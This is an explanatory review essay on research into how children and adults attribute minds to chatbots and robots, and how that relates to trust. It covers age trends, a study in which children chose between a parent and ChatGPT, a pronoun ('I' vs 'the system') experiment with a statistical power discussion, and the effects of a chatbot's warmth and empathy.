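The children rated parents near the maximum, as expected for people, so they seem to have understood the questions. They still attributed most mental capacities to Fluffo, including most of the emotions. Intentions and desires would have been the most relevant category for a tutor that says "I'd love you to try", but Kim and colleagues had to drop it because more than half the answers were missing.

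Age may not be the only reason for the gap between the emotions children attributed to Fluffo and to the SmartBot. Fluffo's users were younger, but Fluffo also had a face, greeted each child by name and came with a story about living in the nearby mountains. During the introductions, the researchers encouraged families to ask it questions such as what its favourite food was. The children had therefore met Fluffo as a character with tastes before they answered the questionnaire, and their answers may partly repeat what it had told them. Kim and colleagues did not include a plainer chatbot for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the presentation.

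The children also wore a cap that shone near-infrared light through the scalp to track oxygen in the blood, a sign of brain activity. One area towards the front of the brain is active when people work out what someone else is thinking. Children who gave Fluffo higher scores for seeing and hearing showed more activity on the right side of this area when alone with it (a correlation of 0.68) and less when a parent joined in (−0.66). Kim and colleagues suggest that these children were working harder to figure out what Fluffo was thinking, and that having a parent there reduced this effort.

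That is plausible but far from established. The analysis covered at most 18 children, and the session with the parent always came last, when Fluffo was no longer new. Greater activity in that area could also mean that a child was puzzled. Children with more activity when alone with Fluffo reported feeling more scared, but they rated their mood only once, after all three sessions. The study found no link between the children's beliefs about Fluffo and how much they talked to it or whether they wanted to play with it again.

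### How the answers change with age

Younger children generally attribute more human-like qualities to machines than older children do. *Is the Device Always Right?* (Girouard, 2021) compared children aged 4 and 5 with children aged 7 and 8, and found that the younger group attributed more human-like characteristics to an unfamiliar voice assistant. In the study by Flanagan and colleagues, the score for mental abilities fell by 0.16 points with each year of age, or more than a point on a three-point scale between the ages of 4 and 11. Children began to say that a machine had to follow its programming around the age of 8, but they began to apply this to cases where the machine hurt someone only around the age of 10.

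Young children also tend to say yes to yes/no questions regardless of subject, which could produce a false decline with age. But the questions about choice offered two alternatives ("had to" or "could choose"), and the answers still changed with age, so the yes bias probably does not explain the whole pattern. The interviewers defined "programmed" for 16 children, mostly because the children looked confused, and 13 of them went on to say that a machine could go against its programming. These may have been the children who understood least to begin with, but the one-sentence definition evidently did not correct their misunderstanding.

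Two results seem to disagree with the decline. Langer and colleagues found no significant link with age, but younger children in their sample tended to attribute more, and 37 children are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Festerling and colleagues found that children aged 9 to 11 attributed more intelligence to voice assistants than children aged 7 and 8 did. This increase and the decline both make sense if older children are learning what the machines can do, such as remember and calculate, while growing more doubtful that they have wills of their own.

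Age is also an imperfect proxy for experience. Flanagan and colleagues found no significant effect of how many kinds of interactive technology a child had encountered, but they did not measure how long children used the devices or what for. Some children based their explanations on their own use of a device. A six-year-old who thought Alexa couldn't get upset had tried to upset it, and it had replied "I'm not sure about that". A current chatbot would probably give a far more convincing reply. Flanagan and colleagues collected their data by 2020, and the survey by Festerling and colleagues dates from 2020 or 2021, so the ages at which children become sceptical may have changed since.

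### What 35 chatbot studies add

In *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, Jayathilake and Ma (2026) reviewed 35 studies published from 2022 to August 2025 on people under 18 and chatbots that run on large language models. They identified four features that seem to encourage children to treat a chatbot as human. Three match the factors in Epley and colleagues' theory of anthropomorphism. A human-like persona, with a voice or a life story, encourages children to use what they know about people to understand the chatbot (19 studies). Help that adjusts to the child makes the chatbot easier to deal with (14 studies), and friendly support provides company (16 studies). The fourth feature, which Jayathilake and Ma added, is the use of non-human characters, such as talking trees and cartoon cats, that respond coherently (10 studies).

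The review also sorts what the children did into five outcomes:

- In 20 studies, children formed social ties with the chatbot, treating it as anything from a reading companion to a parent.
- In 12, they explained breakdowns in human terms. A chatbot that went silent was "tired", "scared" or even "dead".
- In 12, they showed contradictory moral responses. Children said "please" and "thank you", but some teenagers deliberately abused the chatbot.
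- In 10, they explored social boundaries by telling it secrets or asking whether it was happy.
- In 8, they showed what the review calls dual consciousness, meaning that they knew the chatbot was a program but still treated it socially.

The review is useful for learning what can happen, but it is poor evidence about causes. Nineteen of the studies combined interviews or observation with quantitative data, 13 were purely qualitative and only three were purely quantitative. Most consisted of one session or a few short ones. The four drivers are features that researchers *reported* as prompting human-like treatment. They usually appeared together in one product, so the number of studies reporting each driver is a poor measure of how strong its effect is.

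The research on children offers almost no support for a strong claim, in either direction, about the effect of a chatbot saying "I". The review lists the pronoun as a cue in only two of the 35 studies, one of children aged 6 to 10 using a chatbot at home and one of 12-to-18-year-olds talking with a chatbot that spoke as a threatened lagoon. Almost every chatbot says "I", and researchers are unlikely to remark on a feature that rarely varies, so the low count doesn't show that the pronoun hardly matters.

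Jayathilake and Ma go further and argue that coherent conversation is enough to make children see a chatbot as human-like, so making it look less human may achieve little. The trees and cartoon animals show that a chatbot doesn't need to look human for this to happen. But many of these characters had voices, faces or personalities, and children who have grown up with picture books are used to treating talking animals like people. Showing that conversation is enough would require testing a chatbot that converses but has none of these features.

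### Mistake, make-believe or a new kind of thing

Adults often assume that a child who says a machine can think is making a mistake and will grow out of it. Children say this less as they get older, which supports that view. So does the answer of a 10-year-old, not obviously pretending, who told Flanagan and colleagues that yelling at a machine was wrong because "the robot will actually feel really sad". Another 10-year-old also said yelling was wrong, but because it might damage the microphone.

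Children's belief that machines have human qualities may not be a simple mistake, since it can persist after correction. Festerling and colleagues cite an experiment in which children still placed a robot somewhere between a person and a computer after researchers taught them that it lacked human psychological capacities. Not every "yes" to a question about a machine's abilities is clearly wrong, either. A tutoring program that selects the next exercise does, in one sense, make a decision, and a child who says so may understand the product better than one who says it only does what it is told. It is false that the program gets hungry, but whether it "makes decisions" depends on what the child means by a decision, which a yes/no question cannot reveal.

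The children may be playing along. Jayathilake and Ma call anthropomorphism a suspension of disbelief and describe children who say correctly that people programmed a chatbot, then ask what its favourite colour is. This seems to fit at least some of the children who met Fluffo. A five-year-old asked whether a red panda from the mountains can feel sad may well answer from inside the story, as she would about a character in a film. Children who believe it and children who are pretending would both say "yes". Researchers could ask a follow-up, such as "Is it really sad, or just pretend sad?", but none of the yes/no results above separate the two. In their review *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, Festerling and Siraj (2022) resist describing children's responses as either belief or pretence. They suggest that children's idea of what counts as human may change as they grow up with machines that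 have some human qualities and not others.

That suggestion is close to the new ontological category hypothesis, which Kahn and colleagues proposed in work on robots. Adults sort the world into living beings and objects, but children who grow up with responsive machines may come to see them as a third kind of thing, which is clever and perhaps able to choose, but not alive. On this view, a child who says a machine is not alive but thinks for itself is not confused. The hypothesis accounts for the central pattern. It also explains why Flanagan and colleagues found no significant change with age in whether children thought a machine was more like a computer or a person, even though older children credited it with less of a mind.

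There is less support for the bolder claim that contact with talking machines leads children to form a new category. If it does, children with more contact should think differently from those with less. Festerling and colleagues found that exposure to voice assistants explained only 3% of the variation in how far children attributed psychological traits to technology. Children with more exposure also distinguished more sharply between the psychological traits of technology and living things, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the children's general attitude to technology. Children in the survey also described smartphones and voice assistants in much the same way, so the new category could be computers in general rather than talking machines.

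The evidence is too limited to choose one explanation for all children. Small studies have long been a problem in this field. *Child–Robot Relationship Formation* (van Straten, Peter and Kühne, 2019) reviewed 86 studies of children and social robots. At least half had 27 participants or fewer, and all recruited whichever children were convenient. Still, the simple-mistake account fits worst as a general explanation, because it predicts that children who know the machine is not alive will stop believing it can think, and many don't stop. A label that reads "I am not a living person" therefore tells most children over six something they already know, and does not address whether the chatbot chooses, understands or minds.

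### Adolescents

The studies that most directly measured how much children think machines have minds included no one older than 11. Assuming that the decline continues into the teenage years would be guesswork, and the little evidence on teenagers is more about how they treat chatbots than what they think chatbots are.

Some early adolescents still have odd ideas about chatbots. Radesky and colleagues cite a study of middle-school pupils, some of whom thought that ChatGPT was always correct or that it had a gender. According to Jayathilake and Ma, the participants were 9 to 14 and took part in focus groups, so the study cannot show how common such beliefs are. Calling a chatbot "he" may also be a habit of speech rather than a belief about its gender. The belief that it is always correct is more striking, because only eight of the 37 younger children said this of the SmartBot. Older pupils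 may have stopped believing that a machine has feelings and begun to overestimate what it knows, but differences in the products and methods studied could also explain the contrast.

The review reports that some older teenagers form romantic relationships with chatbots and some are deliberately cruel to them, including by trying to provoke an emotional reaction. Jayathilake and Ma conclude that both behaviours are specific to adolescence, and suggest that this kind of romance requires the abstract social thinking that develops at around 12. However, both findings come from a single study, which used Reddit posts and interviews about 13-to-17-year-olds, so it cannot show that younger children don't do the same. The cruelty is also hard to interpret. A teenager might insult a chatbot because she thinks it can be hurt, because she is sure it can't, or because she wants to see what it will say.

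Teenagers who set up role play with a chatbot, as many in the Ofcom survey had, may see its personality as something to write and direct. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of American teenagers in which a third of AI users found conversations with AI at least as satisfying as those with friends. A teenager could report this satisfaction without believing that the chatbot has a mind. A 15-year-old who can explain how a language model works may still turn to one after a bad day, and a questionnaire that asks whether it is alive or has feelings would not detect this.

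## Whether seeing a mind in a machine makes children trust it

Critics of human-like chatbots often argue that human-like wording leads a child to see a mind in the product, and that the child then trusts the product because it seems to have one. The second claim needs its own evidence, because children trust calculators without thinking they have minds, and a girl who knows her baby brother has a mind won't rely on him for facts about dinosaurs.

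"Trust" also covers two different attitudes. Epistemic trust is a willingness to believe what a source says, and a pupil shows it by copying down a tutor's explanation without checking it. Trust in a confidant means expecting someone to listen kindly and keep a secret. A child can have the second without the first, since many children would tell a secret to a pet but wouldn't ask it for help with schoolwork.

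Researchers usually test children's epistemic trust by making them choose between informants. Stower, Kappas and Sommer (2024), in *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?*, tested children aged 3 to 6 this way, and PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* describes the procedure. The children first watched videos of a human and a robot naming familiar objects, which showed them who got the names right. They then saw objects they didn't know. In "ask" trials, they picked whom to ask for the name. In "endorse" trials, they heard both answers and picked the one that seemed correct. Studies of adults often instead let people answer a question, see a machine's answer and change their own. Tests of trust in a confidant are cruder. Stower and colleagues asked the children whether they would rather tell a secret to the human or the robot, which measures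 what children expect to do rather than what they would actually tell.

In *Children prefer to learn from smart devices* (Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues, 2021), 30 children aged 5 and 6 chose between an Amazon Echo smart speaker and a person as a source of information about obscure animals. The children preferred to ask the Echo but did not trust it more than the person. Some may have chosen it just because they enjoyed talking to a speaker.

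### A parent or ChatGPT

In September 2026, Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and two co-authors published an experiment from Uppsala University, Sweden, in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports*. According to SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026), 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds took part. Each child could ask either a parent, waiting by a phone in a nearby room, or ChatGPT's voice mode on a tablet, and only the chosen source would answer.

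For each of 21 questions, the children chose either their parent or ChatGPT. Seven questions were factual, such as how far away the moon is. Seven were personal, such as what the child's first word was. Seven required social inference, such as interpreting someone who keeps looking at you in silence. The scores in the table run from −7 (always choosing the parent) to +7 (always choosing ChatGPT). The figures in brackets show the average number of questions, out of seven, for which the children chose ChatGPT.

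| Type of question | Six-year-olds | Eight-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | +2.23 (4.6) | +2.09 (4.5) |
| Social inference | +2.74 (4.9) | +2.83 (4.9) |
| Personal | −2.60 (2.2) | −4.26 (1.4) |

The children seem to have taken many of their questions to whichever source was more likely to know the answer. One told the researchers, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me." A child can reason like this without believing that ChatGPT feels anything.

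The preference for ChatGPT on social questions is harder to interpret. A child might ask it about a classmate's silence because it seems to understand people, or because she assumes such questions have correct answers a machine can look up. The researchers had made no prediction about social questions. The preference for ChatGPT was slightly stronger on them than on factual questions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

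The team also asked who knows the most. Across both ages, 51% of the children said the AI, 26% said both knew the same amount and 23% said their parent. Only one of the 35 eight-year-olds chose their parent. Yet 94% of the eight-year-olds said the AI could make mistakes, compared with 82% of the whole sample. The older children were therefore more impressed by the AI and more aware that it could be wrong.

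Astor and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested one AI system in one Swedish university city, with a fairly uniform group of families, and they tested the two age groups at different times. Each child had chatted with ChatGPT for about five minutes and seen a demonstration beforehand, so novelty and practice may have made children more likely to choose it. The researchers did not ask the children to explain their choices. The experiment measured only whom children asked, so it can't show that they would believe ChatGPT over a parent who disagreed with it.

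Other research suggests that children outside Uppsala also prefer machines on factual matters. In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026), Lauren Girouard and Susan Gelman summarise their own studies, in which children aged 7 often preferred technological sources to peers, teachers and other adults for science, current events and predictions about the future. In an experiment reported in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, children aged 4 to 6 preferred to ask a voice assistant science questions rather than another child, and they trusted its explanations even when these were circular. Another child is a weak comparison on science, though, and the researchers suggest that the children may have thought the assistant had more expertise.

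### When the machine has been wrong

Even pre-schoolers trust a robot less when it makes mistakes. *Robots versus humans*, from Asia Research News, describes an experiment by Li and Yow in which children aged 3 to 5 saw either a person or the humanoid robot Nao name things, accurately or inaccurately. The person copied the robot's movements to keep the two comparable. Children accepted more new information from an accurate source, whether it was the person or the robot. After inaccurate naming, the younger children were more forgiving of the person than of the robot.

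Children tend to put a source's competence ahead of its human likeness when the two conflict. The New Daily's *Little kids trust know-all robots more than incompetent humans* (2023) reports that pre-schoolers preferred to learn from a competent robot rather than an incompetent human. Stower and colleagues found that children favoured the source with the better record, and favoured the robot when both the robot and the human had been reliable. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues found that children remain sceptical of faulty machines after they start school.

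These experiments make errors easy to spot. A four-year-old who sees a robot call a ball a shoe knows at once that it is wrong, but a pupil who asks a tutor why leaves change colour usually doesn't know the answer. The children who accepted circular explanations from a voice assistant had no obvious mistake to catch. Knowing in general that machines make mistakes may not help much, since nearly all the eight-year-olds in Uppsala knew this and still took most of their factual questions to ChatGPT.

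Some children also have a different idea of what it means for a machine to be trustworthy. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 learners aged 8 to 18 built 119 chatbots. They wrote rules and a personality for each chatbot and set four traits to low, medium or high (scored 1 to 3). A low confidence setting produced hedged answers, and a high one produced flat assertions. A high transparency setting made the chatbot give its sources and limits without being asked.

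| Age group | Average confidence | Average transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary school (8–9) | 2.68 | 2.18 |
| Middle school (10–13) | 2.62 | 2.28 |
| High school (14–18) | 2.29 | 2.59 |

The two younger groups had more confidence in their chatbots than the high-school pupils did, although the lessons had covered AI mistakes and the software was designed to insert errors into some replies. Younger children may take a confident tone as a sign of reliability. But the three groups attended different programmes, one of them online, and only 15 high-school pupils took part, so age may not explain the gap.

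Ten of the middle-school group's 34 hobby chatbots were meant to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One pupil, who had built one chatbot for science and another to mislead, called both trustworthy because "they both do what they're meant to do pretty well". The pupil seems to have meant that they were predictable. Some of the youngest children understood trust in moral terms. Their teacher reported that they felt unable to trust a chatbot character because he had eaten everybody's picnic. If a survey only asks children whether they trust a chatbot, their answers could therefore reflect whether they think it is accurate, does what it is meant to do, or behaves well.

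### Less of a mind, but no less trust

Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2020), in *Shall I Trust You?*, measured both trust and beliefs about minds in 94 Italian children aged 3, 5, 7 and 9. To measure trust, they had each child play a guessing game once with an adult and once with the robot Nao. In each round, a researcher hid a doll under one of two boxes, the partner guessed where it was, and then the child guessed. The partner was always right at first, then always wrong, then always right again. The researchers counted how many rounds each child took to start copying the partner's guesses, to stop, and to start again.

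On average, children followed the robot about as readily as the adult. They also lost trust in the two at a similar rate, and were slower to trust either again after a run of wrong guesses. Yet they rated the robot lower than a human on a 25-question measure of mental states. The seven-year-olds, for example, credited the robot with less perception, knowledge, emotion and imagination. In a further analysis that adjusted for children's understanding of other people's beliefs, the seven-year-olds trusted the robot more than the adult, by 1.33 points on a scale from 0 to 8. The three-year-olds trusted the adult more, by 1.04 points, but the reported standard error of 0.67 is too large for that difference to be convincing.

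The game is very different from tutoring, because neither partner could know where the doll was. Children who better understood what other people can and can't know tended to copy both partners less, which was sensible. The comparison is also between group averages, and Di Dio and colleagues did not report whether individual children who saw more of a mind in the robot followed it more.

*The Minds That Matter* (Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi, 2025) came closer to testing cause and effect by changing what children believed about a robot's mind. In the first study, 95 American children aged 6 to 9 saw pictures of four robots that differed only in colour. The researchers told them that the "Mind" robot could understand, remember, make choices and talk. The "Heart" robot could feel happy, sad or loving and knew what was nice and what was mean, while the "Body" robot could feel hunger, pain and tiredness.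 The fourth robot could do none of the things the child could do. Children rated each robot from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot").

| Question | None of these | Mind | Heart | Body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How similar is it to kids like you? | 0.39 | 1.96 | 1.93 | 1.91 |
| Would you want to be its friend? | 1.19 | 2.26 | 2.38 | 2.17 |
| How nice is it? | 1.48 | 2.32 | 2.55 | 2.21 |
| Would you like to learn from it? | 1.27 | 2.25 | 2.07 | 1.86 |

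Children found a robot more attractive as a friend and as a teacher if it was described as having any kind of mind. The Heart robot's score for learning is the best evidence here that believing a machine has feelings can make children more willing to learn from it, since its description didn't suggest that it had factual knowledge. But the researchers hadn't said what each robot couldn't do, so children may have assumed that a robot with feelings could also think. By the time children were nine and a half, the Heart robot had no significant advantage over the robot with no mental capacities.

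In a later study, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi had children choose between robots. Children trusted the Mind robot over the Heart robot on factual matters, but showed no such preference in a social task that tested which robot they would imitate. These differences between kinds of mind emerged at around age 7 or 8 and grew with age, so by the later primary years children seem to prefer a robot that thinks when they need facts, and to be less selective about which robot they copy socially.

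### Intelligence, feelings and advice

Adults show a similar division. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 American adults to rate ChatGPT's mental capacities from 1 to 100. Ten of the capacities concerned intelligence, such as knowing, planning and deciding, and ten concerned experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. Participants also answered a separate question about whether ChatGPT had conscious experiences.

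Participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer they saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could change their own. The advice really came from earlier human participants and was right 62% of the time, about as often as the people receiving it. When the advice contradicted their answer, participants switched 58% of the time, and their overall accuracy hardly changed.

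| Belief about ChatGPT | Link with following its advice |
|---|---|
| It is intelligent | Strong, positive |
| It has experiences such as emotions | Weak, negative |
| It is conscious | Very weak, negative (correlation −0.10) |

A correlation of −0.10, on a scale from −1 to 1, means that belief in consciousness accounted for about 1% of the variation in how often people took the advice. The statistical analysis was inconclusive about whether there was any link, but gave strong evidence against a positive one. People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they didn't follow it more in the task. Most research on children relies on what they say they would do, and their behaviour could likewise differ.

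The task may have favoured intelligence, because being able to feel doesn't help with estimating the population of Colombia. Adults who wanted advice about a quarrel with a friend might care more about whether the adviser could feel. All these links are also correlations. Colombatto and colleagues did not change anyone's beliefs about ChatGPT, so the results can't establish that believing it was intelligent caused people to follow its advice.

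### Competence as the simpler explanation

A chatbot's competence could lead children both to trust it and to see a mind in it. A chatbot that explains fractions well gives a child a reason to believe its next answer, and its fluency may also make it seem to think. Colombatto and colleagues cite a study in which seeing as few as three answers from a language model led people to attribute greater mental capacities to it. If children respond similarly, those who trust a tutor more will also tend to see more of a mind in it, even if seeing a mind adds nothing to their trust.

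It is hard to rule out that people trust these machines for their competence rather than for having a mind. Colombatto and colleagues' "intelligence" ratings combine competence, such as knowing and remembering, with attributed agency, such as choosing and deciding. Someone who thinks only that ChatGPT knows a lot about countries has a good reason to follow its advice. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi did manipulate whether a robot was described as having a mind, but their Mind robot could also "figure out how to do things and remember things", while the comparison robot couldn't understand anything. A child who cared only about competence would therefore have a reason to prefer the Mind robot as a teacher.

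In several experiments, researchers varied a source's accuracy, and children's epistemic trust usually rose and fell with it. Researchers have also compared human sources with machines, and in several experiments children favoured the machine, although a real human should have had a clear advantage if human likeness alone made a source believable. Age differences are also hard to reconcile with the two-step argument. Ozturk and colleagues cite work by Hoehl and colleagues which found that older children are less likely to see machines as human-like but more likely to trust the information machines provide.

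This evidence does not prove that human-like presentation is harmless to children's judgement. A person differs from a machine in many ways, including what children expect her to know, so children can trust a robot more than a person and still trust a human-like robot more than a plain one. There is some evidence that human-like cues increase trust in adults. Colombatto and colleagues cite studies in which people trusted self-driving cars more when the cars had a name, a gender and a voice, which were irrelevant to how well they drove. They also cite evidence that people are slower to lose trust in a human-like system after seeing it make a mistake. Such cues could affect trust by suggesting that the system has a mind, by suggesting that it is better made or by making it more pleasant to use.

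Researchers could separate these explanations by showing children two tutors with identical records of right and wrong answers, describing only one as having wishes and feelings, and seeing which one the children believed when the two disagreed. None of the studies above included that test or examined every step from a chatbot's wording, to a child's belief that it has a mind, to that child's trust in its answers.

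### Trusting a machine with a secret

A link between seeing a mind in a machine and trusting it is more plausible when the child wants a confidant, because kindness and loyalty seem to require someone who can care. In Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi's first study, giving a robot any kind of mind raised children's wish to be its friend by about a point on a scale from 0 to 3, and children rated the robot with feelings (Heart) as the nicest. But wanting a robot as a friend is not the same as confiding in it, and children wanted to be friends with the Mind and Body robots about as much as with the Heart robot.

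Children may also confide in a chatbot because they believe it has no mind, and so have no reason to fear that it will laugh, be shocked or tell their mothers. They may not think about the company that stores the conversation. Girouard and Gelman found that children under about 11 showed no unease about someone tracking another person's belongings, or about a stranger looking at photos that someone had stored online. Children often held the user responsible, reasoning that anyone who puts something online knows what might happen to it.

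*Who's Raising Our Children* (Leaver, 2026) reports that roughly a third of the 10-to-17-year-olds in Australia's 2026 eSafety survey had disclosed personal information to AI. Some may have thought of the chatbot as a friend, some as a private notebook, and others may only have been giving it the details it needed to answer a question about their health. Researchers could begin to tell these cases apart by asking each child whether the chatbot would mind hearing the secret and who else might be able to read it.

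## What the word "I" changes, compared with voice and warmth

To find out what the word "I" does, researchers have to change that word and nothing else in the product. They have rarely tried this with children, and few studies of children and chatbots treat the pronoun as a cue. The most direct test, by a team working mainly at Google, used adults.

### Twenty answers, two pronouns

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) tested 2,165 Americans aged 18 to 90 (average age 47). Each person clicked "Ask" to send 20 ready-made questions to a scripted imitation of a chatbot. The questions covered medication, health, careers, travel and cooking, such as what the usual dose of an antibiotic is or where the world's tallest tree is. Three dots appeared for a second and a half before each answer, and the content of the answers was the same for everyone.

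The researchers showed half the participants "Here's what I found" before every answer, and the other half "Here's what the system found". Within each half, some people only read the answers, while others also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. This made four groups of about 540 people.

After each answer, participants rated how accurate it was, how risky it would be to rely on it if it were wrong, and whether they would check it elsewhere. At the end, they rated the system's overall trustworthiness and placed it on five scales, such as "machine-like" to "human-like" and "unconscious" to "conscious". These five scales together gave a human-likeness score out of 25.

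| Measure | "I" instead of "the system" | Voice added to text |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness score | No difference found | Higher |
| Overall trustworthiness | No difference found | No difference found |
| Accuracy of the answers | No overall difference found | Higher |
| Risk of relying on the answers | No overall difference found | No difference found |
| Intention to check elsewhere | No overall difference found | No overall difference found |

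The pronoun did seem to matter for two of the five topics, in opposite directions. When the system used "I", people rated its answers about medication as more accurate and less risky, and its answers about careers as less accurate and riskier. The paper's abstract mentions only the medication result, so someone who reads only the abstract will think that "I" sometimes raises trust and never lowers it. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" made the system sound like an expert on medication but merely opinionated about careers. That could be right, but each topic had only four questions, and with five topics and three ratings there were many chances for a difference to appear by chance alone.

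The pattern did not hold up well. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed data from 1,485 of the same people, chosen to balance four generations. It reports no effect of the pronoun on any measure, and does not report the split between medication and careers. Its analysis of the accuracy ratings allowed for differences between people and between questions, so a few unusual questions were less likely to be mistaken for a general pattern. The voice again raised ratings of human-likeness and accuracy.

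The two papers analyse the same experiment, so their agreement about the pronoun is not a replication. An abstract on Google's research site, *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), also describes this experiment, although it gives the sample as 1,530 and could be mistaken for a third study. Google owns the data and sells a chatbot that says "I", and outsiders have to ask for access to check the analysis.

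The voice result also calls for caution, because one of the five scales in the human-likeness score runs from "incompetent" to "competent", and people can find a machine competent without thinking it human-like. When Cohn and colleagues analysed the scales separately in 2026, the voice raised ratings of competence and human-likeness but had no clear effect on whether people thought the system was conscious. The effects on competence and human-likeness were no longer significant once the analysis included education, gender and ethnicity.

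The experiment also shows why a correlation between seeing a mind in a machine and trusting it proves little. People who gave the system a higher human-likeness score rated it much more trustworthy, and the correlation was very strong. Yet adding a voice raised the human-likeness score without detectably raising overall trustworthiness. Some people may give high ratings to everything, and the competence scale builds part of the correlation into the score.

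### How small an effect could go unnoticed

A finding of "no difference" means little if the sample was too small to detect one. Researchers usually express the gap between two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's ratings vary. By convention, they want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. For two groups of n people each, the smallest gap that meets this standard is approximately:

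d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. In the reanalysis, n was about 740 for each pronoun, so d is (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/740), or about 0.15. In the full sample, d is about 0.12.

A gap of 0.15 is tiny, roughly 0.6 of a point out of 25 on the human-likeness score. If someone picked one person at random from each group, the person who had read "I" would give the higher score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most experiments on human-like design can't detect a gap this small. For example, *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust*, a study of industrial robots, reports no difference in initial trust between a robot introduced in human-like terms and one introduced in technical terms. With 51 people, the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.8 or more. The human-like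 introduction also failed to make the robot seem more human-like, so the result is little evidence about the effect of introductions that succeed.

The Google experiment therefore rules out a moderate or large average effect of this change of pronoun on adults' ratings in a short question-and-answer session, but not a small one. It also doesn't show that only voice matters, because the voice effect was itself very small, at about 0.17 standard deviations in the full sample and 0.13 in the reanalysis. If the pronoun had an effect of 0.13, an experiment the size of the reanalysis would fail to detect it about one time in three. Neither paper reports a direct test of whether voice had a larger effect than the pronoun.

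An average can also hide the effect of "I" if the word makes some people more trusting and others more wary. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, compared human-like descriptions of AI products with descriptions that avoided such language, and concluded that human-like wording may influence groups differently.

A more basic limit is that the researchers changed very little. Every answer began with the same formula, and Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that people may have stopped reading it. They checked that participants were listening to the audio, but do not describe checking whether anyone noticed the pronoun. The alternative version also contained human-like cues. "The system found" still presents the system as an agent that finds things, and both groups saw three dots that looked like somebody typing. A purely function-based version might have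 begun with "Search results".

A chatbot that tells a lonely 13-year-old "I care about you" every evening for six weeks is claiming a feeling and a relationship, whereas one that says "I found" claims only to have looked something up. The teenager also chose the subject, has a history with the chatbot and may want the sentence to be true. The adults in the experiment sent questions that someone else had written and left after 20 answers. Nobody asked them how close they felt to the system, so the experiment provides no evidence about attachment. It is much more relevant to a tutor that says "I think you added the bottom numbers" to a pupil who uses it for ten minutes, although that pupil is a child and the participants were adults.

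### When several cues change together

Experiments that change several cues at once tend to find clearer effects. Cohn and colleagues describe one in which young adults, aged 21 on average, used a customer-service chatbot. One version replied instantly and never referred to itself, while the other paused before replying and said "I" and "me". People found the second version more human-like and trusted it more, but the pause, the pronouns or both could explain the difference.

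The experiments on self-driving cars have the same problem. They gave the car a name, a gender and a voice together, so a designer could learn from them that the combination works, but not whether the voice would work without the name. The two specially prompted versions of Gemini that Ibrahim and colleagues compared also differed in many ways at once.

Cohn and colleagues describe an experiment that varied whether a conversational agent used more "I" or more "you". Users preferred statements about themselves. This result concerns preference rather than trust, but it suggests that how much a chatbot focuses on the user may matter more than how it refers to itself.

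Explicit descriptions of a machine's mind also have more effect than a pronoun. In *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, people played two games for money with bots. In one, they decided how much to give away, and in the other, how much to hand over in the hope that the bot would return some of it. Written descriptions of the bots' capacity to feel affected people's generosity, and descriptions of their capacity to think and act affected people's trust. Children, too, were keener to befriend robots that Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi described as having minds. These descriptions came from the researchers, however, and children may discount similar claims that a product makes about itself.

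### Warmth, competence and two kinds of empathy

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot's overall manner. The 115 participants were mostly students, with an average age of just under 21. Each had 18 short exchanges with Gemini 2.0 on one assigned topic (biology, American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships).

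For 58 participants, hidden instructions set the chatbot's warmth and competence to minimal, medium or maximal. For the other 57, the instructions varied two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy means working out what someone else is thinking or feeling, and affective empathy means sharing the feeling. A tutor shows cognitive empathy by saying "It sounds as though the bottom numbers are the confusing part", and affective empathy by saying "Oh no, now I'm sad too". Each participant encountered all nine combinations of their two traits and rated each one on seven-point scales. The table shows how much the average rating rose when a trait went from minimal to maximal.

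| Trait | Human-likeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No clear change | +2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No clear change |

Warmth did most to make the chatbot seem human, but people's trust depended most on its competence. This fits evidence that children also tend to give more weight to a machine's track record than to its resemblance to a person. The large effect of competence is unsurprising because the minimal setting made the chatbot less capable and coherent, and people have good reason to distrust poor answers. The effect of warmth is more troubling because a friendlier tone increased trust somewhat without improving the answers.

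The two kinds of empathy had different effects. Expressing shared feeling, the more doubtful claim for a machine to make, made the chatbot seem more human but had no detectable effect on trust. Expressing understanding increased both trust and how human the chatbot seemed. It also doesn't require a first-person pronoun, so a developer could remove every "I" from a tutor's replies and still have the tutor express understanding.

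Most of these changes happened between the minimal and medium settings. Going from medium to maximal warmth made no clear difference to human-likeness or trust. If the same is true of other chatbots, toning down an effusive tutor to a friendly one may barely change how human it seems.

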